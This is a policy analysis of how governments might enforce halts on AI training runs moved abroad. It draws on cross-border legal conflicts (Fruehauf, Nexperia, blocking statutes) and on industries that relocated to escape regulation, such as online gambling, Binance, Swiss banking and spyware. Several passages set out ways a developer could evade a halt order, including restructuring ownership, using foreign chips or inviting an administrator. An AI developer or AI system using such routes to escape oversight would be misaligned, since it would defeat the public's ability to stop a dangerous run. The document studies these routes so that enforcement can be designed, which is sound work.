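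The host would then recognize a qualifying order for a short time without judging its merits. It might have 24 hours to make the operator pause the job and preserve the weights, and the pause would lapse after 14 days unless the host's own officials confirmed it. An EU regulation on freezing criminal assets creates a comparable arrangement. A member state that receives an urgent order from another has 48 hours to decide on it and another 48 to act, and for listed serious crimes it cannot check whether the conduct is also a crime under its own law. Britain's 56-day sanctions procedure works similarly with countries that do not share a union with Britain.

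Each government would also need a contact point authorized to act at night and on weekends. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime, already keep a network of such contacts to preserve data. Operators would have to keep records of large runs and who paid for them.

The agreement should also specify who pays for mistaken orders. At $3 an hour per chip, a 14-day pause of 20,000 H100s costs about $20 million in rent. If the home state promised to cover that rent when the host found the order unjustified, operators would have less reason to fight orders, and the home state would have a reason to issue them carefully.

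The main objection is that allies would not agree to enforce US orders without judging each one for themselves. The unexplained June 2026 order to Anthropic, which some observers saw as retaliation, gives them good reason to be cautious. A British government bound to enforce such orders could end up punishing a company for quarreling with the White House. It might also suspect Washington of using a halt to deny Britain access to a leading model.

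A temporary pause addresses part of this objection. The ally would keep the final decision, and the home state would have two weeks to show its evidence. The ally would still act before seeing that evidence, but an unnecessary two-week pause does fairly little harm and is easy to reverse, whereas the harm from someone copying a finished model is greater and hard to undo. Permanent recognition without review seems unrealistic outside the EU, whose members share a court and a large body of law.

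The United States would have to accept the same terms as its allies. If France asked it to pause a training run in Texas, American officials would need a law that let them do so, and the developer would immediately challenge them in court. Congress would therefore have to authorize pauses at the request of foreign governments before the United States could promise to enforce its allies' requests.

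## What happens when two governments give opposite orders?

If the UAE allowed the hypothetical developer to continue a training run that Washington had halted, the developer could still stop without breaking Emirati law, because permission to train does not oblige it to do so. It could therefore satisfy both governments by obeying the stricter one, though it might owe rent on chips it no longer used.

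A developer can usually obey both governments when they order a halt on different terms. If one forbids runs above 10²⁵ operations and the other forbids runs above 10²⁴, the developer can stay below the lower limit. The orders conflict only if one government requires something the other forbids, for example if the US government orders the developer to delete the weights while Emirati prosecutors order it to keep them as evidence.

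A true conflict arises when one government orders a halt and another forbids the developer to comply. In a 1993 case on British reinsurers, the US Supreme Court found no such conflict because British law allowed their conduct but did not require it.

### The trailers for China

In the Fruehauf case, a French court made an American-owned company carry out a sale that the US government had forbidden. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, the truck maker Berliet ordered trailers from Fruehauf-France in late 1964, intending to export them to China. Shareholders affiliated with Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned about two-thirds of the French company. The US embargo on China also covered American-controlled companies abroad, so the Treasury told Fruehauf Corporation to stop the sale. Berliet refused to cancel and could have claimed more than 5 million francs in damages, roughly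 three times the contract price.

The French directors went to court. In February 1965 a judge appointed an administrator to run Fruehauf-France for three months and carry out the contract, and a Paris appeals court upheld the appointment in May. The appeal judges put the company's survival above the wishes of its majority shareholders, since breaking the contract could have ruined the company and left more than 600 people without jobs. The US Treasury accepted that the Americans had lost control of the subsidiary and did not punish them.

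Unlike the Dutch judges in the *Sensor* case, the French judges could rely on ordinary company law and did not need to decide how far American jurisdiction extended. A Gulf court could do the same if a data center company's local partners complained that losing the halted developer would bankrupt the company.

The Treasury's response also creates an awkward incentive. If losing control of a subsidiary excuses the parent, a developer that wants its run to continue might welcome a court-appointed administrator. American prosecutors would want to know whether the developer had prompted the lawsuit itself.

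### How Nexperia split in two

Nexperia, the Dutch chip maker whose chief executive the Americans wanted replaced, makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe. Sites in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips and package them. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the US Entity List since December 2024.

The 2025 Dutch order on Nexperia let the economy minister veto transfers of equipment, money and knowledge. According to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, the order allowed and required exports from all Nexperia's factories to continue. After China blocked exports from the Chinese factories, the company could not obey both governments until China granted exemptions.

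An Amsterdam company court then suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. Managers in China told employees they could ignore instructions from abroad, according to The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. Nexperia complained in its *Update on company developments* (2025) that the Chinese units had refused to pay for wafers, opened unauthorized bank accounts and misappropriated the corporate seals, which authenticate documents in China.

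Even after the minister suspended his order, the court kept its own measures in place and the company stayed divided. In May 2026 Wingtech revealed that it had sued in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) explains that Wingtech also wants Nexperia to get the Dutch measures lifted or else hand over its businesses for nothing. A court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

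In November 2026, Chinese and Dutch courts gave directly opposed orders. On November 2 the Dongguan court issued a ruling that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling assets or intellectual property. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that on November 11 the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from using the ruling that way and ordered it to withdraw two of its Chinese claims. Penalties for violating the Dutch order could total up to €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the Dutch ruling had no effect in China. It also warned that anyone who helped to breach the Chinese court's orders might be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

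Both sides have lost heavily. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

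A split might disrupt an AI developer less than it did Nexperia. Nexperia's Chinese factories needed European wafers, and its European factories needed somewhere to package them, but two data centers that each hold the weights and the training code can operate independently. If a halt order led local managers in a host state to break away, they could finish the training run while headquarters obeyed the order.

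### Laws that forbid obedience

The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996, in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the US laws it lists, and lets them recover damages from whoever caused them losses by applying those laws. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously harm its interests. The Commission updated the list in 2018, when the United States brought back its sanctions on Iran.

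That November, Telekom Deutschland canceled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, without giving a reason. Telekom Deutschland's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. Bank Melli sued, and on December 21, 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban applies even if no American official has told the company to act. A company may still end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed law, it must prove that it had another reason.

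The court also told German judges that, before reinstating a contract, they had to weigh how much Telekom stood to lose in the United States and whether it had asked the Commission for an exemption. So a European operator that cut off a halted developer might have a defense even under the blocking statute. It would not need that defense now, because the statute covers only listed laws, and the Commission would first have to add an American halt law to the list.

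China has built a broader system. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese citizens and organizations sue anyone who helps carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against them. Regulations issued in April 2026 go further by letting officials declare that a foreign measure reaches too far, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. Officials first consider international law, the foreign state's connection to the conduct and the harm to China. After the declaration, nobody may help carry out the measure, and foreigners who do may be put on a "Malicious Entity List" and face frozen assets, trade bans or deportation. The regulations also assert China's own jurisdiction abroad, which none of its earlier rules had done, according to Morgan Lewis' *China issues new regulations on countering foreign extraterritorial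 jurisdiction* (2026).

A US order that only stopped an American developer would probably not trigger these rules. They would matter if the US government threatened a Chinese cloud company for serving that developer. The Chinese government could then forbid the cloud company from ending the lease, and the company could sue any bank that froze the rent payments.

### When a foreign government compelled the conduct

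A company that breaks American law because another government forced it to may have a defense in a US court. In 1970 a federal judge in Delaware ruled for oil companies accused of an illegal boycott, because Venezuela's government had forbidden them to sell to the refiner that was suing. The defendant generally has to show that the foreign government ordered the conduct under threat of penalties, rather than just permitting or encouraging it, and that the conduct took place on that government's own territory.

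A blocking statute, which forbids companies to comply with a foreign law, may not excuse a company for breaking that law. In 2001 executives of Bro-Tech, a Pennsylvania company charged with selling water-purification resins to Cuba, argued that Canadian, British and EU laws forbade them to comply with the American embargo. The judge refused to dismiss the charges because those laws left the company free to turn down Cuban orders for ordinary business reasons, and so had not compelled the sales. A developer could likewise stop a training run because it had become too expensive, so it would be hard to argue that a ban on obeying a US order to stop had forced it to continue.

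American judges also examine what the foreign law requires. Chinese vitamin C exporters accused of fixing prices said China had ordered them to, and China's commerce ministry agreed. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that judges should give a foreign government's statement about its own law respectful consideration but need not accept it. Three years later, an appeals court accepted the ministry's statement and threw out a verdict of about $147 million.

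The hypothetical developer would have its strongest case if Emirati officials ordered its engineers to keep the chips running and threatened them with prison. The case would be much weaker if the developer had asked for that order, since the Supreme Court suggested in 1958, in a dispute over Swiss bank secrecy, that deliberately seeking a foreign legal obstacle could count against a company. Most of the precedents concern antitrust law or access to documents, and a judge would probably be less forgiving if the U.S. government had shown that the model endangered the public.

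### Google DeepMind between London and Washington

Google DeepMind has its main laboratory in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company that also owns Google. Google runs data centers in many countries, so Alphabet both develops AI models and operates the data centers. Suppose a training run uses chips in the United States, Britain and Finland, and Parliament has given British ministers the power to halt training, which they lack today.

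| Part of the project | What Washington could do | What London could do |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet and its executives | Impose fines, freeze accounts, bring charges | Fine its British business |
| London researchers | Make Alphabet lock them out | Order them to stop, and arrest those who refuse |
| California researchers | Order them to stop, and arrest those who refuse | Very little |
| Chips in the United States | Cut the power | Forbid London staff to use them |
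| Chips in Britain | Make Google end the job | Cut the power or seize the servers |
| Chips in Finland | Make Google end the job | Forbid London staff to use them, or ask Finland for help |

If Washington halted the run and London had no objection to the run, Google could lawfully stop everywhere. An order like the June 2026 one to Anthropic would also bar most of the London staff from their own model.

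If the British government alone ordered a halt, Google would have to stop the work in Britain. It could probably move the run to California if nobody in London helped and the order did not expressly cover the parent company. British ministers could threaten Alphabet's business in Britain to stop the transfer. Losing that business would hurt, but Alphabet earned about half of its 2024 revenue in the United States and less than a third in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. A British halt would therefore take some very good researchers off the project but might not end it.

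The hard case is one where the United States orders Google DeepMind to halt and the British government forbids it to comply. Ministers could try to use the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Britain used in the pipeline dispute. The act lets them forbid people doing business in Britain to comply with certain foreign trade measures that apply outside the foreign state's territory and damage British trading interests. The penalty for complying anyway is a fine. An American order presented as an export control would fit the act better than a general safety rule, which might not count as regulating international trade.

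Google would still have several lawful options. Its American staff could shut down the American chips, an act that would take place inside the United States. Google could ask Washington to exempt the British part of the work, or ask London to let it comply. It could also stop the British part for a genuine commercial reason, such as the expense of continuing without the American chips, but inventing a reason after the order arrived would be risky given the *Bank Melli* ruling. While it negotiated, it could save the weights and, if London's direction allowed, pause the job.

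If neither government gave way, Google would have to break one country's law and argue compulsion or hardship there. The British government could go further by putting an administrator in charge of the laboratory, as the French court did with Fruehauf-France. The administrator would have the staff, the British chips and any weights stored in Britain, but Google could cut the laboratory off from everything else.

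### Whom companies obey

Companies facing American sanctions have usually obeyed Washington, even when their own governments objected. The French oil company Total announced in May 2018 that it would leave a large Iranian gas project unless it got an American waiver. It had spent less than €40 million on the project, but had more than $10 billion invested in the United States and relied on American banks for over 90 percent of its financing. Total left that August, the same month the EU's updated blocking statute took effect.

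A company that compared only the penalties would obey the Americans, because theirs were much larger. Germany could fine a company up to €500,000 for violating the blocking statute. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had paid almost $9 billion to settle American charges over business with Sudan, Iran and Cuba, much of it legal in Europe.

China's first use of its blocking rules shows that even a government willing to defy American sanctions may want its banks to be careful. On May 2, 2026, the commerce ministry forbade compliance with American sanctions on five refiners accused of buying Iranian oil. But Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that China's financial regulator had advised the largest banks to suspend new loans to those refiners. The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned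 refiners* dates that advice to before May 1, so it may no longer have applied after the ministry's order. The order also allows exemptions for companies that would suffer exceptional hardship (Fortune, 2026).

When both governments can seriously harm a company, it looks for a license from one to do what the other requires. In the first lawsuit under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, a foreign customer had withheld $11.86 million from a Chinese shipbuilder after the United States sanctioned the shipbuilder. A Chinese court seized the customer's ship. The customer then obtained an American license to pay, and the two settled within 39 days of the filing, according to Orrick. The Austrian bank BAWAG closed its Cuban customers' accounts in 2007 because an American fund was buying it. Austria opened a case under the EU statute, and the bank reinstated the customers once Washington allowed it.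 A developer ordered to stop training is less likely to get a license, because permission to continue would defeat the purpose of the order.

These cases may exaggerate American influence, since companies that quietly ignored sanctions rarely make the news. Companies with little to lose in the United States are also less likely to comply. Fortune notes that China's smaller private refiners, which depend less on the American financial system than state refiners do, have kept buying discounted oil from sanctioned countries. The founders of a fugitive project who had already given up their American assets would be more like those refiners than like Total.

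Employees may also fear a different government than their company does. Nexperia's headquarters obeyed the Dutch court, but its managers in China, who lived under Chinese law, did not. If the British government ordered Google DeepMind's researchers to keep a run going and Alphabet told them to stop, Alphabet could dismiss them and close their accounts, but only British police could arrest them.

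## What happened when other industries moved abroad to escape regulation?

Total left Iran because it had far more to lose in the United States than in its gas project. Businesses in several other industries tried to avoid such a choice by moving abroad, or by moving only the part the law covered. These cases can be compared by what moved, what the home state still held, how long enforcement took and how much of the activity survived. Here, "home state" means the state whose rules the business wanted to avoid, even if the company never had its headquarters there.

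### Online gambling

Gary Kaplan ran an illegal sports betting business in New York in the early 1990s. After his arrest there in May 1993, he moved it to Florida and eventually to Costa Rica, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eleven Individuals and Four Corporations Indicted on Racketeering, Conspiracy and Fraud Charges* (2006). MoneyWeek's article *David Carruthers* adds stops in Aruba and Antigua and dates the arrival in Costa Rica to 1998. By January 2004 the company, BetonSports, had close to a million registered customers and was taking more than $1 billion in bets a year, eWeek reports. Most of the gamblers still lived in the United States, even though the company had moved its staff and computers abroad.

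Prosecutors had been investigating BetonSports since 2001, according to the Washington Examiner's *BetOnSports.com founder gets 4-plus years* (2009). A grand jury indicted Kaplan and ten others on June 1, 2006, and the indictment stayed secret for more than six weeks. In mid-July the FBI arrested the chief executive, David Carruthers, a British citizen who was changing planes in Dallas on his way to Costa Rica. On July 17 a federal judge ordered BetonSports to stop taking American bets, and the FBI began instructing four telephone companies to cut off its service.

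BetonSports shut its website immediately, according to The Tico Times (2006). It soon closed its call center in Costa Rica and laid off 1,200 people, the newspaper later reported. Kaplan stayed free until March 2007, when police in the Dominican Republic arrested him with Interpol's help, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Betonsports Arrested* (2007). He was sentenced to four years and three months and forfeited $43.6 million, which prosecutors said was more than half of his wealth. Carruthers got 33 months, according to The Register's *Gambling boss gets three years* (2010).

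The court order worked within a day, but the company had already spent eight years in Costa Rica, and it had shareholders in London and a chief executive in custody. In October 2006, Congress made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept most payments for illegal online bets, and other operators reacted in different ways. PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, was listed in London. It stopped serving Americans within days, and its shares lost more than half their value. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, kept their American players and gained many of PartyGaming's.

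American banks mostly refused to handle the money, so the poker companies allegedly disguised deposits as purchases of things like jewelry and golf balls from hundreds of fake online shops, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $731 Million Settlement* (2012). In April 2011, four and a half years after the law passed, prosecutors charged eleven people and sued the companies.

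PokerStars settled with the U.S. government in July 2012. It forfeited $547 million, agreed to repay about $184 million that Full Tilt owed to players outside the United States, and had to stay out of American real-money poker until the law allowed it. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *PokerStars settles for $731 million, buys Full Tilt, pays players* (2012), it admitted no wrongdoing and acquired Full Tilt's assets, which it planned to relaunch from Dublin. PokerStars kept its customers outside the United States, and New Jersey let it return in 2016. Its founder, Isai Scheinberg, was one of four defendants still at large when the company settled. He pleaded guilty in 2020 and received no further prison time.

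The arrests did not end sports betting from Costa Rica either. A company called 5Dimes accepted American bets there from at least 2011 and later forfeited more than $46.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Offshore Internet Sports Betting Company Agrees to Forfeit Over $46.8 Million*.

In 2003 Antigua, which hosted many betting companies, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the American measures broke a promise to open the market for recreational services. The WTO ruled for Antigua and let it suspend American companies' intellectual property rights up to a value of $21 million a year (Wohl, 2009, *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*). Antigua could have allowed the copying of American films or software up to that value.

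The ruling changed little. According to IP-Watch (2017), the unpaid damages had reached about $200 million by 2017, the United States had offered about $2 million, and Antigua was still only threatening to use its right to retaliate. *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026. A small compute haven might also win its legal argument, yet its customers' banks might not return and its executives might stay in American prisons.

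### A crypto exchange with no headquarters

Changpeng Zhao founded Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in Shanghai in 2017. It left China ahead of the government's ban on such exchanges, according to Courthouse News. After that, Zhao long insisted that Binance was decentralized and had no headquarters. In a complaint, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) described a "maze of corporate entities" so confusing that Binance's chief strategy officer once called it a Canadian company, Fortune (2023) reported.

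Having no headquarters did not help Binance much, because it had customers in the United States. It announced in 2019 that it would block them, but executives helped the most valuable ones open new accounts through offshore companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. Between August 2017 and October 2022, American users brought Binance more than $1.6 billion in profit.

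The Justice Department began investigating Binance in 2018. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty to breaking laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. That was more than twice its profit from American users, but only a little over a third of its revenue for 2022. Zhao, who lived in Dubai, also pleaded guilty and resigned. The UAE has no extradition treaty with the United States, so he could probably have stayed there, but that would have left his company in open conflict with American prosecutors.

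Zhao served four months in prison and paid a $50 million fine, less than 0.2 percent of his estimated fortune, according to FactCheck.org's *Addressing Trump’s Claims About the Pardon of Binance Founder*. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. Four months later, Zhao said at Mar-a-Lago that Binance wanted to do "much more business in the US", according to Bloomberg's *Binance’s Zhao Touts US Growth Bid at Trump Family Crypto Bash* (2026).

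Binance was still the world's largest crypto exchange in October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion, according to PBS News' *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* (2026). The company had once claimed to be based nowhere, but by then it had a license in Abu Dhabi, and it asked a court there to freeze the stolen assets. Lawyers called the resulting order one of the largest freezing orders ever made (Nagraj, 2026, *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction ‘one of largest freezing orders ever made’*). An AI developer that moved abroad to escape regulation and feared theft of its weights would also need a court's help, and would have to trust its host state's judges.

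### Swaps without a guarantee

American banks escaped some rules on swaps by changing a few lines in their contracts. In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a variable one. The insurer AIG collapsed in 2008 and needed a federal rescue after losses on swaps, many of which it had made through a London office. In 2010 Congress therefore required most swaps to pass through clearing houses, which stand between the parties, and many to trade on regulated platforms.

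In July 2013 the CFTC said that many of these rules would apply to an American bank's foreign affiliate if the parent guaranteed the affiliate's debts. Several of the largest banks then removed the guarantees from their London affiliates' swaps, but the affiliates kept the same offices, staff and owners. Reuters reported in 2015 that some parts of the American swaps market had lost 95 percent of their trading volume in less than two years. The London affiliates' swaps were still regulated under European rules.

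The home state had all the leverage it needed, since the parent banks were in New York under federal supervision. The problem was the test it had chosen for deciding which foreign affiliates its rules covered. In 2016 the CFTC extended its rules on collateral to foreign affiliates that a parent includes in its own accounts, with or without a guarantee. It proposed a similar test for other swap rules the same year but never adopted it, and in 2020 chose a much narrower one.

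A halt statute could fail in the same way. If it covered foreign companies that a developer "controls", the developer could sell 51 percent of its Gulf subsidiary to a friendly investor and keep sending it code. A test based on facts about the project, such as who supplies the weights or directs the run, would be harder to avoid by changing who owns the company.

### Swiss bank accounts

In 1934 Switzerland made it a crime for bankers to reveal their clients' secrets, and for decades foreigners used Swiss accounts to hide money from their tax authorities. In 2007 a former UBS banker, Bradley Birkenfeld, told American officials how UBS helped its American clients do this. UBS had a large business in the United States and could hardly survive an indictment there. In February 2009 it admitted its role, paid $780 million and handed over about 250 clients' names. That August it agreed to a procedure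 covering 4,450 accounts. A Swiss court objected in January 2010, and the Swiss parliament had to approve the agreement before the rest of the data could be sent.

Some of UBS's clients had meanwhile moved to Wegelin, a private bank with no offices outside Switzerland. But Wegelin needed an account at another bank to handle dollars, and it used one at UBS in Connecticut. American prosecutors seized more than $16 million from that account in 2012. Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed. Dozens of other Swiss banks then paid to avoid prosecution, and in 2018 Switzerland started automatically sending account data to other countries' tax authorities.

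The banks survived, and Switzerland is still a leading center for foreign wealth, but the secrecy that had attracted tax evaders is mostly gone. This is the most complete success among these cases, and the host state changed its own practice. It took more than 70 years to begin, and about a decade to complete after Birkenfeld came forward. A halted developer that left an American hyperscaler for a small foreign operator would resemble the clients who moved to Wegelin. The operator might well have a dollar account, but someone would have to find it within weeks.

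### Gene therapy and a baby with three genetic parents

Two medical cases look more like an AI training run moved abroad to escape regulation, because the people involved wanted a result nobody had achieved, and they did not depend on a stream of paying customers.

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to insert genes into the bone marrow cells of two patients with beta-thalassemia, an inherited blood disease. He treated one in Jerusalem and the other in Naples. His university's committee on human experiments had considered his proposal for about a year and rejected it that same month. The *Los Angeles Times* revealed the experiments in October. Cline stepped down as head of his department's blood and cancer division, and he lost federal research grants after an investigation by the National Institutes of Health.

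The treatment apparently neither helped nor harmed the patients. American doctors did not begin the first approved gene therapy trial until 1990. Cline's punishment may have made others more careful, but the methods of 1980 were also too crude to work, so the ten-year gap is poor evidence that the punishment deterred anyone.

John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, did succeed in avoiding a US restriction by going abroad. He wanted to help a Jordanian couple whose children had died of Leigh syndrome, a disease the mother passed on through her mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. Zhang's team moved the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and fertilized it. Since late 2015, Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering proposals to start a pregnancy with an embryo altered in this way. The team made the embryo in New York and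 transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where, Zhang said, there were no rules. A healthy boy was born in April 2016.

The public learned of the birth in September 2016. The FDA had leverage over Zhang because he had a clinic in New York, but it did not tell him to stop advertising the technique until August 2017, 16 months after the birth. Doctors in Ukraine and Greece went on to use similar methods, which Britain licensed under supervision.

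In both cases, one step took place abroad and the rest of the work stayed at home. The home state could punish the doctors because they came back, but each had finished before any official intervened. Their projects were also so small that no supplier or power company would have noticed anything strange, since an embryo fits in a small frozen container.

### Spyware vendors that changed countries

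Companies that make spyware, software that secretly copies the contents of someone's phone, sell mainly to governments. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add such software to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates its members' export controls on arms and technology with military uses. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the restrictions loosely.

Spyware vendors responded to regulation by setting up subsidiaries in countries with looser rules, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). It draws on the think tank's Mythical Beasts project, which mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024. For example, the Israeli company QuaDream set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, built a spyware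 business in Cyprus and moved it to Greece after Cypriot police investigated him in 2019. The United States sanctioned him in 2024, but researchers continued to find his companies' spyware in use.

Moving abroad did not always save spyware vendors. QuaDream reportedly closed in 2023, soon after researchers at Microsoft and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab exposed its spyware. But the Atlantic Council finds that founders and staff routinely move to new companies once their old ones attract scrutiny. It recommends that export controls on AI follow key people as well as company names, and that they cover resellers and investors. A halt order could likewise name the researchers who know how to continue the training run. That would be a heavy restriction on people who had broken no law, so a court would probably want it narrow and temporary.

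The *Mythical Beasts* data show that relocation was common, but they don't show how much spyware there would have been without export controls. Many of the governments that might have stopped the trade had mixed motives because they bought spyware themselves.

### A developer that needs no customers at home

The American authorities did best against BetonSports, PokerStars, Binance and UBS, all of which wanted to keep American customers. Those customers' payments left records at American banks. They also provided most of BetonSports' revenue, so losing them destroyed the business. BetonSports was easy to investigate because it accepted American customers, which let federal agents in St. Louis open betting accounts under false names.

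A project that wants to finish a model before selling anything offers none of this. It can run on money investors have already paid in, and an agent cannot place a test order for an unfinished model. The spyware vendors and the two doctors needed few or no customers in the state whose rules they avoided, and they generally got further before anyone stopped them. So few cases are only suggestive, but the mechanism is plausible.

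Most leading AI developers are not in that position today. They have American customers, and some have, or are about to have, public shareholders. In that respect, a company like Anthropic is closer to PartyGaming. The greater danger is a developer that resembles PokerStars, such as a privately owned company willing to take the risk or a group of researchers who leave a company that complies.

Lancieri and colleagues count online gambling among the businesses that can evade local rules cheaply. A developer could sell a finished AI model the same way, and the data center that trains it doesn't have to be in the home state or near the customers.

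### Penalties that come too late

Illegal bets and hidden bank accounts do harm gradually, so stopping them after five years still prevents further harm, and fines can compensate some of the victims, as they did for Full Tilt's cheated players. An order to halt an AI training run fails at its main purpose if it takes effect after the run has ended. Prosecutors needed about five years for Binance, while a developer with chips ready abroad might need only about three weeks to finish a run.

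That comparison is a little unfair to prosecutors. They spent most of those years finding evidence and building a criminal case, while a government issuing a halt order already knows the developer's name and what it is doing. The time from the order to the shutdown is more relevant, and at BetonSports it was less than a day. To repeat that, a government would have to list the developer's foreign leases, operators and bank accounts in advance and have letters to the companies involved ready to send. The FBI had prepared in this way, so its letters to the telephone companies went out on the same day as the judge's order.

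Late punishment can also deter people in advance if they expect it to be severe. Kaplan lost years of freedom and half his money. But Zhao spent four months in custody, kept his fortune and received a pardon, and PokerStars ended up with its main competitor's assets. A founder who thought a finished model would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars might accept that risk. One who expected the model to be powerful enough to bargain over would be even harder to deter. Ordinary engineers have less to gain, and the case of Carruthers, an employee who went to prison, is probably more relevant to them.

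### The supply of chips

None of these industries depended on anything as scarce as advanced AI chips. The nearest equivalent was the banking system, which the poker companies needed. They deceived banks by working through many small payment processors, each of which found a bank willing to open an account. A halted developer can try the same trick with shell companies and resellers, but there are thousands of banks and very few suppliers of advanced AI chips.

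Lancieri and colleagues explain that money alone cannot quickly create another source of chips, because few companies know how to build and run the factories and a handful of firms employ nearly all the engineers who can design the chips. This gives the home state leverage over future training that it never had over gambling. That leverage would be much less useful against a training run on chips already installed, just as refusing to sell BetonSports new computers would not have closed its website.

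The hold may also weaken. According to the same article, the shortage of chips will probably be easier to overcome than the shortage of good training data.

### Which cases become famous

All these examples are well known because something dramatic happened. Prosecutors announce the arrest of an executive, and journalists write about a baby or a secret experiment, but nobody announces that a small betting company has moved to another island and operated quietly since. Counting only prosecutions therefore makes the home state look stronger than it is.

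It is just as easy to overestimate evasion, because a company that considers leaving, asks its lawyers and decides to comply does not make the news. If evasion is as rare as Lancieri and colleagues think, these laws have most of their effect through decisions that no one can observe. In that case, the famous escapes come from unusual companies that were the most determined or had the least to lose.

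A better test would track every company in an industry from the day a new rule took effect, including those that stayed. The Atlantic Council's map of spyware vendors comes closest, though it includes only vendors that have been discovered. Counting the online poker sites that served Americans in October 2006, and recording what each did over the next five years, would provide better evidence about a halt order than any single arrest. The results would still need adjusting because a halt, unlike a gambling law, fails if even one capable project evades it.

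### The cases side by side

The enforcement times below have different starting points, because some businesses were already abroad when the rule appeared and others left because of it.

| Case | What moved | What the home state still held | How long enforcement took | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetonSports | Company, staff and computers | American customers, phone service, a traveling executive | 8 years after the move to Costa Rica, then a day after the court order | Little of the company, though rivals continued |
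| PokerStars | Little, since it already served Americans from abroad | American customers and banks | 4½ years after the 2006 law | Its business outside the United States, and a later legal return |
| Binance | Its headquarters, which it claimed not to have | American customers | About 5 years after the investigation began | The world's largest crypto exchange |
| US banks' swaps | Legal responsibility for the trades | The parent banks | About 3 years for the collateral rules, with other gaps left open | Much of the trading abroad |
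| Swiss accounts | Clients' money | UBS's American business and Wegelin's dollar account | Decades, then under 2 years after Birkenfeld came forward | Swiss banking, with much less secrecy |
| Cline's gene therapy | Two treatments | His grants and university position | Less than a year after the treatments | The experiment was complete, but he did not continue it |
| Zhang's embryo transfer | One step of the procedure | His New York clinic | 16 months after the birth | The technique, in other countries |
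| Spyware vendors | Subsidiaries, staff and investment | Export licenses for work still done at home | Years, and often never | Much of the industry, under changing names |
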